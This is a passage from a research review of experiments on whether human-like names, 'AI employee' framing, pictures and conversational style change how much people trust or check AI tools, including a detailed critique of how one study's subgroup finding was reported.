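The closest studies change something other than the name. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), researchers added greetings to a language model's answers and found that some of them significantly increased people's reliance on it. A name could have a similar effect, but a greeting is part of how a tool talks. Yanit (2025), in *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?*, varied the job title of conversational AI across tasks of different importance, which tests a role label rather than a personal name. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment with 22 people,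 who revealed more about themselves to a chatbot presented as a person even when they knew it wasn't one, but disclosing personal information to a chatbot is different from accepting its answers.

A larger recent experiment, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), tested several human-like designs for financial decision support on 1,256 people. No two designs differed only in name, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a name. The researchers warn that human-like designs can lead people to overestimate an AI's competence, which matters most in fields such as finance and healthcare.

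Evidence from people at work is just as limited. There seems to be no name-only experiment in which professionals did their own jobs. Hodge and colleagues used students training for business, and Sánchez Olszewski had members of the public play recruiters. Szeli's Ginmon customers did have experience with the kind of product tested, and the name made little difference to them.

In the closest study of workers, a text described a factory robot as either "Paul" or "UR-5". Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022), in *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, concluded that such wording can raise workers' initial trust. In a dissertation on the same subject, *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing*, Kopp (2022) found that seeing the robot as more human-like increased trust only among workers who thought it would cooperate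 with them, not among those who saw it as a competitor.

If the same is true of office software, a first name might increase trust among staff who expect the tool to help them but have no effect on those who expect it to replace them. But the workers read a whole passage in human-like language, and the name was only a small part of it. The researchers also measured trust rather than reliance. In Kopp's second experiment, with students, the wording made no significant difference, but building a gearbox with a real robot raised trust considerably. Employees' own experience of a tool may soon matter more than how the organisation introduced it.

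### Does task complexity explain the disagreement?

The table compares the studies. "Down" means that people followed or tolerated the named machine less than the unnamed one.

| Study | What the machine did | Direction | Size | Participants | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge and colleagues, first experiment | Recommended an investment | Down | 10.5 points, in the 2018 draft | 108 MBA students | Nothing reported |
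| Hodge and colleagues, second experiment | Simple or complex investment tasks | Up if simple, down if complex | No figure in the abstract | Investors, as the researchers call them | Perceived complexity of the task |
| Szeli | Managed a falling portfolio | Down, but uncertain | Sold 1.4 times as fast | 258 people in Germany, half of them customers of a robo-adviser | Nothing |
| Hermann and Alberhasky's "Alex", as told by Dolan | Advised switching funds | Up | Similar to a partner's advice | 298 people in relationships | Nothing reported |
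| Sánchez Olszewski | Estimated candidates' chances of success | None in the full sample | 4 points down among those who passed both checks | 750 online participants | Photograph and pronoun |

Complexity would explain the conflict if people thought Alex's task was simple and the other machines' tasks were complex. This is partly plausible. Managing a portfolio for months and predicting a graduate's career from exam results are both complicated, whereas Alex only had to recommend one of two funds.

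But Alex's task also looks a lot like the one in Hodge and colleagues' first experiment, where a name reduced reliance. Both involved recommending an investment, and choosing a fund requires some view of how markets will behave. Rebalancing, the simple task in the second experiment, is closer to arithmetic. If recommending an investment counts as complex, the result for Alex contradicts the theory.

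The theory depends on how complex people think the task is, and the other researchers don't appear to have asked them. Anyone who already knows the results can make the theory seem to fit by calling Alex's task simple and the others complex. The second experiment is therefore evidence that complexity can matter, but the other studies neither confirm nor refute the theory.

The kind of trust involved might explain the conflict just as well. The working paper linked the robo-adviser's lower ratings to its credibility, while Hermann and Alberhasky linked Alex's success to a feeling that the adviser cared. If a name makes a program seem warmer but less expert, people deciding about an inheritance in a study about their relationships may have cared more about warmth, and MBA students assessing a recommendation more about expertise. Sánchez Olszewski similarly suggests that when a task has no social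 side, people treat AI as a utility and so don't care how human it seems. That wouldn't explain why a name helped with rebalancing, though, since rebalancing has almost no social side.

The conflict may also be partly due to the names themselves. Each study tried only one name, so none can separate the effect of having a name from the effect of the particular name, whether Charles, Alex or Maya. In Szeli's survey, the English name Charles appeared in a German text. It may have struck people as old-fashioned or upper-class, and another name might have done better. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign several names at random and check that the effect appears with most of them.

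If task complexity matters, the effect of a name would vary by task. The name might make FDA reviewers more likely to accept Elsa's answer when it copies a dose from a report, and less likely when it looks for a pattern across thousands of side effects. Reviewers are already unlikely to look for mistakes in easy tasks, but language models can still make them, and the name would then reduce checking further. Average deference across all of Elsa's work could stay the same even as reviewers missed more wrong doses.

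## What happens when a named AI is presented as an employee?

Studies of a first name on its own have measured agreement and intentions, not the errors people let through. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) counted the errors that professionals let through. They gave managers in human resources (HR) and finance a set of documents containing planted errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee named Alex had.

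On average, the label had no significant effect on how accurately managers reviewed the documents, how often they asked for a second reviewer or whom they held accountable. Differences appeared only among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on an organisation chart, who did worse when they thought an "AI employee" had written the documents. Several news reports presented that result as if it applied to everyone.

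Wiles teaches at Boston University, and the three co-authors work for the research institute of BCG, the consulting firm. The detailed results are in a draft from March 2026. A newer version followed on 1 July. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, quotes the same main figure from the July version, a 16% fall in error detection.

### Which organisations put AI on the chart?

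The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives at private companies, about 85% of them in the United States. Of the respondents, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on their company's organisation chart or on a "work chart", which shows people and software together.

Interviews with managers provide some examples. An executive at a logistics company described an AI, which the researchers call Orion, with a job description and performance targets. At another company, which has an agent named Kevin, people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*.

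Wiles and colleagues also give the invented example of an AI employee called Heath Ledger, which handles a finance department's invoices. It matches each invoice to an order, writes a memo about any discrepancy and recommends whether to pay. It can schedule a routine payment by itself, but a human manager must approve it before any money leaves, and that review is the last chance to catch a mistake.

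Among managers who reported that their company has AI on its organisation chart, 31% worked at firms with more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17% of other managers. They were more junior on average, and slightly more of them used generative AI every week (85% against 77%). Half said their organisation presents AI as a teammate, twice the share among other managers, but they were also more likely to say it presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%).

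### Five documents and three stories about who wrote them

The experiment ran in January 2026, according to its public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026). Of the managers surveyed, 857 returned to take part. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813: 261 in the AI tool group, 274 in the AI employee group and 278 in the human employee group.

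HR managers reviewed five job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed five budget documents. They had 20 minutes to get through as many as they could, flagging errors and adding comments. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, in varying order. Only the introduction differed. For finance managers, it gave these details:

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
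| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who drafted the documents | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time in use or on the team | Recent | Six months | Six months |
| Place in the organisation | None given | Direct report, on the department's chart | Direct report, on the department's chart |

After reading the documents, 76% of managers in the tool group correctly reported who had written them, and the figure was 13 points higher in the AI employee group. The framing came across more clearly than in the vignette study by Hoffmann and colleagues, where the label barely changed how people saw the AI's role.

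### Precision, recall and F1

The researchers scored each manager using F1, a measure that combines two simpler ones. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which are errors.

precision = 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.67

recall = 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.50

Recall is the share of the errors that the manager caught. It is the measure closest to overreliance because it falls when a manager misses errors, as this one did with the other 12. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that were right, so it falls when a manager flags text that has no errors.

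F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A manager who flagged all 100 lines of a document with 20 faulty lines would have a recall of 1, but a precision of only 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33. A manager who flagged only one line, which was faulty, would have a precision of 1, but a recall of only 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10.

Managers in the tool group had an average precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.41 and an F1 of 0.48. Experienced managers working under time pressure therefore missed nearly six in ten errors, even when they believed they were checking a tool's output.

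### No average effect

Across all 813 managers, changing "AI tool" to "AI employee" made little difference. The ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors in the draft.

| Outcome | AI tool group | Change with "AI employee" | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.003 | −0.04 to +0.03 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.003 | −0.04 to +0.04 |
| Asked for a second reviewer when it carried a risk | 46% | +2 points | −6 to +11 |
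| Share of responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% | −1 point | −7 to +4 |
| Share of responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 0 to +6 |

This null result is more informative than one from a small study, because the data are hard to reconcile with an average fall in F1 of more than about 8%. The strongest sign of an effect is the extra responsibility assigned to the AI, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

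Managers didn't check a person's work differently either. Their average F1 for the human Alex was within 0.001 of the figure for the tool.

Compared with the "AI tool" label, the "AI employee" label also made little difference to managers' confidence in signing off the documents, their keenness to adopt AI or their worry about their jobs. But it raised the share who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58% in the tool group.

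### Managers who already have AI on the chart

Wiles and colleagues argue that the label should matter only where people find it credible. "Your AI employee" may sound like a figure of speech at a company that has never treated software as staff, but it describes something real at one that lists AI agents on its organization chart. The researchers therefore grouped managers by their survey answers about these charts. Managers gave those answers before they saw any label, so the label can't have affected the grouping.

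Among managers with AI on the chart, the "AI employee" label reduced F1 by an estimated 0.069, or about 16% of the tool group's average of 0.44. Recall fell by 0.071 from 0.37, so a manager would catch about six of 20 errors instead of seven or eight.

These managers were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for a second reviewer (from a base of 50%). They assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves (from 51%) and 8 points more to the AI (from 19%).

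At the other organisations, F1 rose slightly, by 0.015. Weighting the two estimates by the size of each group gives almost exactly the average effect:

0.23 × (−0.069) + 0.77 × 0.015 ≈ −0.004

To explain the result, Wiles told Dunham that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet usually think they made it themselves, but if the spreadsheet is called Steve, they may come to think Steve made it. Wiles also suggested that managers assume their organisation wouldn't assign them a bad AI employee. The experiment didn't test either explanation. Managers with AI on the chart didn't become more confident in signing off ALEX-3's documents, so a higher opinion of the work probably doesn't explain why they missed more errors.

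### How solid is the subgroup result?

The subgroup is small. If the share with AI on the chart was still 23% among the 813, the subgroup had about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each label. Only 713 managers have F1 scores, mostly because some submitted no review, so about 55 remain for each label.

The statistical evidence also varies by outcome. Showing that the chart matters requires a difference in the label's effect between managers who have AI on the chart and those who don't. The published figures imply a p-value for that difference of about 0.004 for requests for a second reviewer and about 0.03 for F1. For the responsibility that managers assigned to themselves and to the AI, the p-values are about 0.06 and 0.075, so both differences are significant only at the 10% level. Wiles and colleagues also call the fall in precision significant, but it didn't differ significantly from the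 change at other organisations (p ≈ 0.16).

These p-values are most convincing if the researchers planned the split before they saw the data. Bedard registered the three labels, five groups of outcomes and a target of about 260 people per label, which the study met. The public part of the registration has nothing about organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil (2026), who read a later version of the paper for a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, writes that the split was not the primary one registered. Multiplying each p-value by five is a simple way to allow for the five groups of outcomes. The result for second reviewers would still be significant (0.02), but the result for F1 would not (0.16).

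The published effects are also probably larger than a direct comparison within the subgroup would show. To gain precision, the researchers assumed that having AI on the chart affects managers in the tool group and the human group equally, and they estimated that effect from both groups together.

For responsibility, this assumption is clearly wrong. Managers who read that a human had written the documents assigned the AI no responsibility, whether or not their organisation had AI on the chart. In the tool group, managers assigned the AI 12% at organisations without AI on the chart and 19% at organisations with it. Pooling the two groups captures only about half of that seven-point gap, and the model counts part of the rest as an effect of the words "AI employee".

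The published coefficients make it possible to work out roughly what the average was for each label inside the subgroup:

| Managers with AI on the chart | AI tool | AI employee, reconstructed | Direct difference | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Asked for a second reviewer | 50% | 69% | +19 points | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | 46% | −5 points | −9 points |
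| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 25% | +6 points | +8 points |

The reconstruction is approximate because the researchers also adjusted for factors such as department, AI use and, for F1, an earlier review test. All four differences are still in the same direction. But with about 60 people per label, chance could easily produce the differences in F1 and responsibility. Only the increase in requests for a second reviewer would stand out slightly from chance.

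Wiles and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the human employee group as the baseline, and concluded that managers treat AI employees differently from human ones. The second analysis doesn't add independent support for the role of the chart, because changing the baseline doesn't change the model. The estimates of how much the chart matters are identical to the third decimal place.

Even if the subgroup effect is real, the chart may not be the cause, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the organisations people worked for. They checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or working for a firm with more than 1,000 staff produced the same pattern, and none did. Firm size showed the opposite pattern for responsibility, with the label shifting it from managers to the AI at smaller firms, although AI on the chart is more common at large ones.

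The researchers tested these explanations one at a time and did not include seniority. In the survey, 43% of those with AI on the chart were managers below director level, compared with 30% of the others. Junior managers may be more used to having someone above them check their work, which could make them more likely to ask for a second reviewer.

### Is asking for a second reviewer a form of deference?

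The researchers asked managers twice whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. The first time, the answer didn't affect their tickets, and 97% of the tool group said yes. The second time, managers who said yes would gain three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lose three if they had caught more than half. Those who said no kept the tickets they had. The 22-point increase comes from the answers to this second question.

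The researchers call this request "costly", but only managers who had done well lost anything by making it. In the subgroup, average recall was 0.37 even with the "AI tool" label, so most of these managers had probably caught fewer than half of the errors, which made asking for help the right decision for them.

The "AI employee" label made managers' decisions about asking for help match their performance more closely. The researchers counted a decision as correct if a manager asked for help after catching few errors or declined it after catching many. In the subgroup, the label raised the share of correct decisions by about 17 percentage points.

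These managers checked less accurately, but more of them declined to let the documents go out on their own approval. This combination doesn't fit well with simple deference.

But this doesn't show that the managers had become better judges of their own work. If nearly everyone has missed more than half of the errors, anything that makes people ask for help more often will also make their decisions look wiser. A second measure compared each decision with the manager's own estimate of how well they had done, and the label made no significant difference to that measure.

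Kropp, a co-author, told Rogelberg that managers were "passing the buck" and creating work for others. The managers may also have been protecting themselves. Heil quotes the researchers as saying that an extra review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone".

Whether the final documents would be worse depends on the second reviewer, and the experiment didn't have one. Suppose there are 20 errors, and a second reviewer catches 37% of whatever the first one missed. Taking the published effects at face value, the outcome would be:

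| | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the first manager catches | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Chance of a second review | 50% | 72% |
| Errors the second reviewer adds, on average | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Total caught | 9.7 | 9.7 |

In this example, the company catches the same number of errors with either label but pays for 44% more second reviews with the "AI employee" label. If the second reviewer checked less carefully because a manager had already looked at the documents, more errors would get through with that label.

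### Responsibility that nobody can enforce

A company can train, discipline or dismiss Alex, but none of these would matter to ALEX-3, which is software. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap that can arise because people may see the AI as responsible for a mistake, while only humans and the organisation's own procedures can be held accountable for it. One manager they interviewed said that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, and then concluded that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

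The researchers connect this to a distinction in economics between formal authority (the right to approve something) and real authority (effective control over what happens). A manager who signs off ALEX-3's budget without reading it keeps formal authority but has given up real authority.

The experiment measured only perceived accountability. Managers divided 100% of the accountability for "these documents", rather than blame for a particular error, among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else. In each analysis of the subgroup, managers still assigned themselves the largest share of the responsibility for ALEX-3's documents, at more than 40%.

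The story may also justify some of the shift. In the tool version, the manager had used the tool to write the documents, while in the other version ALEX-3 had written them. Someone who writes a document normally bears more responsibility for it than someone who only approves it, so managers could reasonably take more responsibility in the tool version.

### The name was only one of several changes

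The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because ALEX-3 and the tool differed in other ways too. ALEX-3 had a name, a job, a manager, a place on the org chart and six months on the team, while the tool was nameless and new. A sensible manager might check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months, regardless of their names.

To isolate the effect of the name, the researchers would have needed to test a tool called ALEX-3 or an AI employee without a name. ALEX-3 is also a poor test of a personal name, because the number makes it look like a product version and may have weakened any impression of a person. A company that calls its agent Kevin is using a stronger cue than ALEX-3.

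On average, managers who read about the whole package, including the name, reviewed the documents about as accurately as managers who read about a nameless tool. If the name alone made people much less careful, something else in the package must have roughly offset that effect. That is possible, since the word "teammate" had opposing effects in the student experiments by Harris-Watson and colleagues, but nothing in this experiment suggests it.

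### How 16% of a subgroup became 18% of everyone

Many more people have read about this study than have read the draft. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own article, appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in May. According to BCG's notice of the article, when companies framed AI as an employee, "managers identified 18% fewer errors", managers' own accountability fell by 9 points and the AI's rose by 8. The notice attributes these results to a study of more than 1,200 managers, but in the March draft the 9- and 8-point shifts were found in the subgroup, which had fewer than 200 people in the experiment.

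Other accounts repeated the simpler version. Rogelberg reported in *Fortune* that people in the AI employee group found fewer errors, without mentioning the subgroup. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026), in *MIT Technology Review*, gave the 18% figure and concluded that a name matters "a lot". The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it didn't test giving the AI a name separately from giving it a job.

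Krass, writing for a research centre at MIT, reported both that there was no overall difference and the result for the subgroup. Dunham also reported both, writing that the label "barely" changed anything for most managers. But Dunham's article opens by saying that managers check AI less carefully as soon as they think of it as a coworker. Heil stated the overall result first and called the rest "evidence for a pattern, not as a law".

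The size of the effect also varies between accounts: 16% in the March draft and in Dunham's article on the July version, 17% in Heil's post and 18% in the BCG notice. The draft's 16% is a fall in F1, which also counts false alarms, so it isn't strictly a fall in errors caught. Recall, the share of errors caught, fell by about 19% of the tool group's average. Different measures or revised data could explain the spread, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in any of the estimates. Leaving out the subgroup matters much more, because the headlines would lead a company with no AI on its chart to expect 18% fewer errors caught, when the best estimate for such companies is no change.

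Some writers also reported survey results as experimental ones. Rogelberg wrote that people in the AI employee group were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In a summary for their institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues likewise listed damage to trust and professional identity among the experiment's findings.

In the March draft, the label had no detectable effect on worry about jobs. In the survey, managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate tend to worry more about their jobs and have less trust in how the company will use AI, but they also tend to be more optimistic about AI. The survey can't show that the description caused any of this, since companies that call AI a teammate may also be replacing more staff with it. The magazine article may draw on further analysis that isn't in the draft.

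### What the researchers recommend

Kropp told Rogelberg that companies that give AI a name or put it on the org chart should expect people's behaviour to change and should manage that change. The researchers don't tell companies to avoid either practice, despite the title of their article.

Wiles and colleagues recommend that every AI agent have a human owner who is explicitly accountable for its work. They also recommend that companies set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and design escalation so that a second review adds to careful checking instead of replacing it. The experiment didn't test any of these measures. Researchers could test the first by adding a sentence to ALEX-3's introduction telling managers that they own its work and will answer for its mistakes, then checking whether managers with AI on the org chart catch more errors.

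## Do voice, picture and manner of speaking matter more than the name?

A tool's manner of speaking does more than its first name to make it seem human, and a picture may also do slightly more than a name. But making a tool seem more human often doesn't raise people's trust in it, and the effects on their behaviour vary. Few researchers have tested whether making a tool seem more human leads people to accept more wrong answers.

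### What makes a tool seem human?

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* provides the most direct comparison. In that experiment, 1,256 people, mostly Americans, asked a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot was called either David or a code such as "bot#156", and was shown with either a photograph of a person or an image of a computer. It wrote in either a friendly style with small talk or a detached, procedural one. The researchers tested all eight combinations, so, contrary to the earlier description, the experiment isolates the effect of a name on how people see a chatbot.

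Participants rated how human the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale. The friendly style raised the rating by 0.29 points and the photograph by 0.20, although the photograph's effect was borderline (p = 0.050). The name raised it by 0.007 points. With this many participants, the name's true effect is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points in either direction.

When the chatbot wrote in a detached, machine-like style, giving it a name and a photograph instead of a code and a computer image also made no detectable difference to how human it seemed. If the same is true of office tools, a "Document Assistant" that makes small talk may seem more human than an "Elsa" that writes in a detached style.

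None of the three features detectably changed trust, whether the questions were about the chatbot's competence or its warmth.

People also cite conversation when explaining what makes a chatbot seem human. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat for about four minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and then explain what made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, yet 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked them directly. Questionnaires may therefore prompt people to report beliefs that play little part in how they use a tool.

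Human-like language about a tool seems to matter less than how the tool itself writes. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of imaginary products, such as two tutoring apps, with only one product in each pair described in human-like language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust that product. An announcement that Elsa "understands" reports may therefore have little effect on trust, at least among people who only read about the tool.

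### More conversation without more trust

In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to four versions of the chatbot, which differed in presentation and warmth. The human-like presentation used a human emoji, informal language, varying delays and the name Alex or a local equivalent. The warm versions expressed empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted their personality to the user's. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

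On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot version with both human-like presentation and warmth 0.39 points more human than the version with neither. They also engaged with it more, by 0.25 standard deviations as measured from the chat logs. That version also wrote more, which may have encouraged people to write more too.

Participants' trust did not rise on average, either on the questionnaire or in a game with real money. In the game, each person had 100 points and could send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot determined how many to return. People sent almost the same number of points to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough that a true difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely.

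This is good evidence that human-like design didn't make people expect more generosity from the chatbot. It is weaker evidence about deference at work, where staff have to judge whether an answer is correct, because the chatbot talked about everyday subjects such as food and nobody had to find a mistake. But the human-like versions didn't seem more competent or intelligent either, which gives some reason to doubt that people would have trusted their facts more.

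The averages may hide differences between countries. Human-like design raised reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan the version with human-like presentation but no warmth lowered it. Each version had only about 100 people per country, though, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. With three versions, six outcomes and six countries, they made 108 comparisons, of which about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The results give a multinational firm reason to test a persona in more than one country, but they don't establish that Japanese staff would dislike it.

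### A doctor on the screen

A picture can suggest expertise as well as humanity. In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012) tested a computer aid for diabetes decisions on younger and older adults. People trusted the aid more and followed it more often when the screen showed a doctor, according to a summary in *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues, 2022). The aid was right 67% of the time, so some of the extra agreement could have been with wrong answers.

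Kopka and colleagues then tested a doctor's picture in their own experiment and found no effect. In May 2021, they asked 494 Americans without professional medical training whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed medical care or could treat himself. A mock symptom-checking app then contradicted each person's answer, and they answered again. The app's screen showed a young male doctor, an AI icon or a company logo.

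People rated their trust at 4.50 out of 7 with the doctor and 4.51 with the logo. With the doctor, 79.4% changed their answer to match the app's, compared with 77.5% with the logo. The data are compatible with the doctor lowering that share by up to about 7 percentage points or raising it by up to about 11, so they rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Participants had noticed the pictures, since 97% later recalled which one they had seen.

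Readers can also use the published figures to separate right advice from wrong. The man had athlete's foot, and an expert panel judged that he could treat it himself.

| First answer | People | Changed it after the app disagreed | Result of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it himself (right) | 307 | 235 (77%) | Wrong answer |
| Needs medical care (wrong) | 187 | 149 (80%) | Right answer |

People followed the app almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The share with the correct answer fell from 62% before the advice to 45% after it. This severe overreliance occurred whatever the app looked like. The mistake was mild, however, since seeing a doctor about athlete's foot does no harm.

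The two experiments may have had different results because Kopka and colleagues gave people only one case. They suggest that a human-like picture matters only once people can judge how accurate a system is. If so, their result applies better to a patient who opens an app once than to an analyst who uses the same tool every day. A picture of a doctor is also unlike most workplace portraits. A friendly face beside Clara's discharge letters would make it look like a person without suggesting medical training.

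### A car called Iris

The evidence for voice comes from an older study, *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), in which Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and others had the same self-driving car with the name Iris, a female gender and a recorded human voice. The voice gave much the same information that an experimenter gave people in the unnamed self-driving car.

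On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the car. People in Iris stayed calmer than those in the unnamed self-driving car (d = 0.68), judging by their heart rate and how startled they looked on video. The researchers call this "behavioral trust", but it is a bodily reaction and differs from reliance measured by decisions, since nobody had to accept or reject advice from Iris. Heart rate and visible startle were only weakly correlated (0.28), so they may not reflect the same thing.

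On the questionnaire, people in Iris did not report significantly more trust than those in the unnamed self-driving car (p = 0.14). The researchers found a significant difference in overall trust (d = 0.48) only when they combined the questionnaire with the physical reactions. They also measured how long people looked away from the road, perhaps the closest equivalent to a reviewer who stops checking. People in both self-driving cars looked away less than 3% of the time, so there was no sign that the name and voice made drivers less attentive. But each drive lasted only about six minutes, and drivers might get bored on a longer one.

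People in Iris also blamed the car, its designers and its manufacturer less for the crash than people in the unnamed self-driving car did (d = 0.44). People in the ordinary car blamed them least. The other driver had clearly caused the crash, so the result suggests that people may blame a human-like machine less when it isn't at fault. It doesn't show that they would excuse Iris for causing a crash, or Elsa for leaving out a death.

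The experiment combined the name, gender and voice, so it can't show which of them mattered. The later result for David makes the voice a more likely cause than the name, though David gave advice in text and Iris in speech.

### An adviser people didn't want to ask

Human-like design can also affect whether people consult a tool at all. In *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, Back, Morana and Spann (2023) had people at a German university trade imaginary shares for real money. Some could type questions to Charles, a robo-adviser with a picture and a chatty style. Others could click a button to get the same recommendations from an adviser with no name or face.

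People asked Charles for advice 3.1 times on average and clicked the button 5.5 times. Almost 30% never asked Charles, compared with 12.5% who never clicked the button. Their trust in the two advisers did not differ significantly. The advice followed the strategy with the highest expected profit, so people who ignored it were mostly relying too little on a good tool.

Back and colleagues suggest that asking a human-like adviser for help makes people feel dependent or incompetent. But people also had to type to get advice from Charles, which takes more effort than a click. The researchers reply that the total number of messages to Charles, including small talk, was not significantly lower than the number of clicks. That doesn't rule out effort as an explanation, because someone might enjoy typing "How are you?" and still find it a nuisance to type a request for advice every round.

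The researchers also measured a common mistake, selling shares that have gained value and holding on to those that have lost it. People with Charles seemed slightly more prone to it when they had to ask for advice, but not when both advisers gave their recommendations automatically. The difference among people who had to ask was statistically weak, and they earned about the same with either adviser (€12.29 and €12.24).

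If the explanation about dependence is right, a persona could matter more for a chatbot that staff must consult than for software that adds a summary to every file. A junior employee might ask "Clara" fewer questions than they would type into a search box, and so make mistakes that the chatbot's answers would have prevented.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

The table separates what people reported from what they did.

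| Study | Human-like features | Trust on questionnaires | Behaviour or physical reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues | Doctor's picture | Higher | Followed advice more often |
| Waytz and colleagues | Name, gender and voice | No significant difference | Calmer after a crash |
| Kopka and colleagues | Doctor's picture | No significant difference | Followed advice about as often |
| Back and colleagues | Name, picture and chat | No significant difference | Asked for advice less often |
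| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, emoji, style and warmth | No significant difference on average | Engaged more, risked the same amount of money |
| *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* | Name, photograph and style | No significant difference | Not measured |

In the experiments with Iris and Charles, people reacted differently to the human-like version but did not report significantly different trust. An organisation that surveyed its staff only about trust could have missed both differences. None of the participants was using an AI tool in their own job.

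Research on robots is more favourable to human-like design. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* cites a meta-analysis that pooled many studies and found that human-like design had a robust positive effect on trust in robots. That result may not apply to text-based tools, and it concerns trust rather than reliance.

### Does expertise reverse the effect?

How people react to a human-like tool may depend on how well they know the subject. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, participants received investment advice from a chatbot and rated how risky it would be to follow. Those who knew little about finance tended to see slightly less risk the more human they found the chatbot, while those who knew a lot tended to see more.

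The researchers split this relationship into an indirect part and a direct one, as Harris-Watson and colleagues did for the word "teammate". Here the indirect part depends on perceived competence. Someone who finds the chatbot human-like may consider it more competent, which makes its advice seem safer. The figures give the change in perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point of perceived human-likeness.

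| Knowledge of finance | Through belief in competence | Direct | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2.3 out of 7) | −0.093 | +0.042 | −0.05 |
| High (5.6 out of 7) | −0.060 | +0.161 | +0.10 |

Most of the reversal comes from the direct part. Knowledgeable people still thought a more human-seeming chatbot was more competent, but something else about it worried them. The researchers suggest that a warm tone in financial advice may feel uncanny or seem like a sales pitch.

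If this holds for expert staff, the same persona could reassure a trainee who can't yet judge the tool's answers while making an experienced reviewer in the same office more suspicious. The trainee would then be more likely to rely on the tool too much, while the reviewer might catch more errors or reject more good work.

The evidence for this is thin. The test of whether knowledge changes the direct relationship gave p-values between 0.049 and 0.084 across versions of the analysis. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so their split has the same weakness as the one by Harris-Watson and colleagues.

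Participants rated their own knowledge, which is a poor measure of professional experience. Those who rated it highly tended to trust the chatbot more overall, so the study doesn't show that experts distrust AI. It also didn't measure whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice. Expertise covers only part of a job, too. An FDA reviewer who knows cardiology thoroughly may ask Elsa to write database code and depend on the answer as much as a beginner would.

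### Good tools and bad tools

Some evidence suggests that human-like design may do harm by helping a tool keep people's trust as it becomes less reliable. Kopka and colleagues describe an experiment by de Visser and colleagues in which people trusted a human-like system less than a technical one while both were highly reliable. As reliability fell, trust in the human-like system declined more slowly.

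Bailey (2025) found a similar pattern in *Human or Machine?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow. In one experiment, 44 participants, nearly all students, had to identify the locations shown in 30 Google Earth images. Each received advice from an apparent human teammate and an AI teammate, although Bailey had written both sets of answers in advance. The AI was either a plain technical system or "Pixie", which wrote warmly and expressed enthusiasm about joining the team. The AI's answers were right either 90% or 60% of the time.

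After each answer, participants marked which teammate had influenced them more, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). They then saw the correct location, so they could learn how good the AI was.

| AI teammate | AI's accuracy | AI's influence | Participants' correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 77 | 73% |
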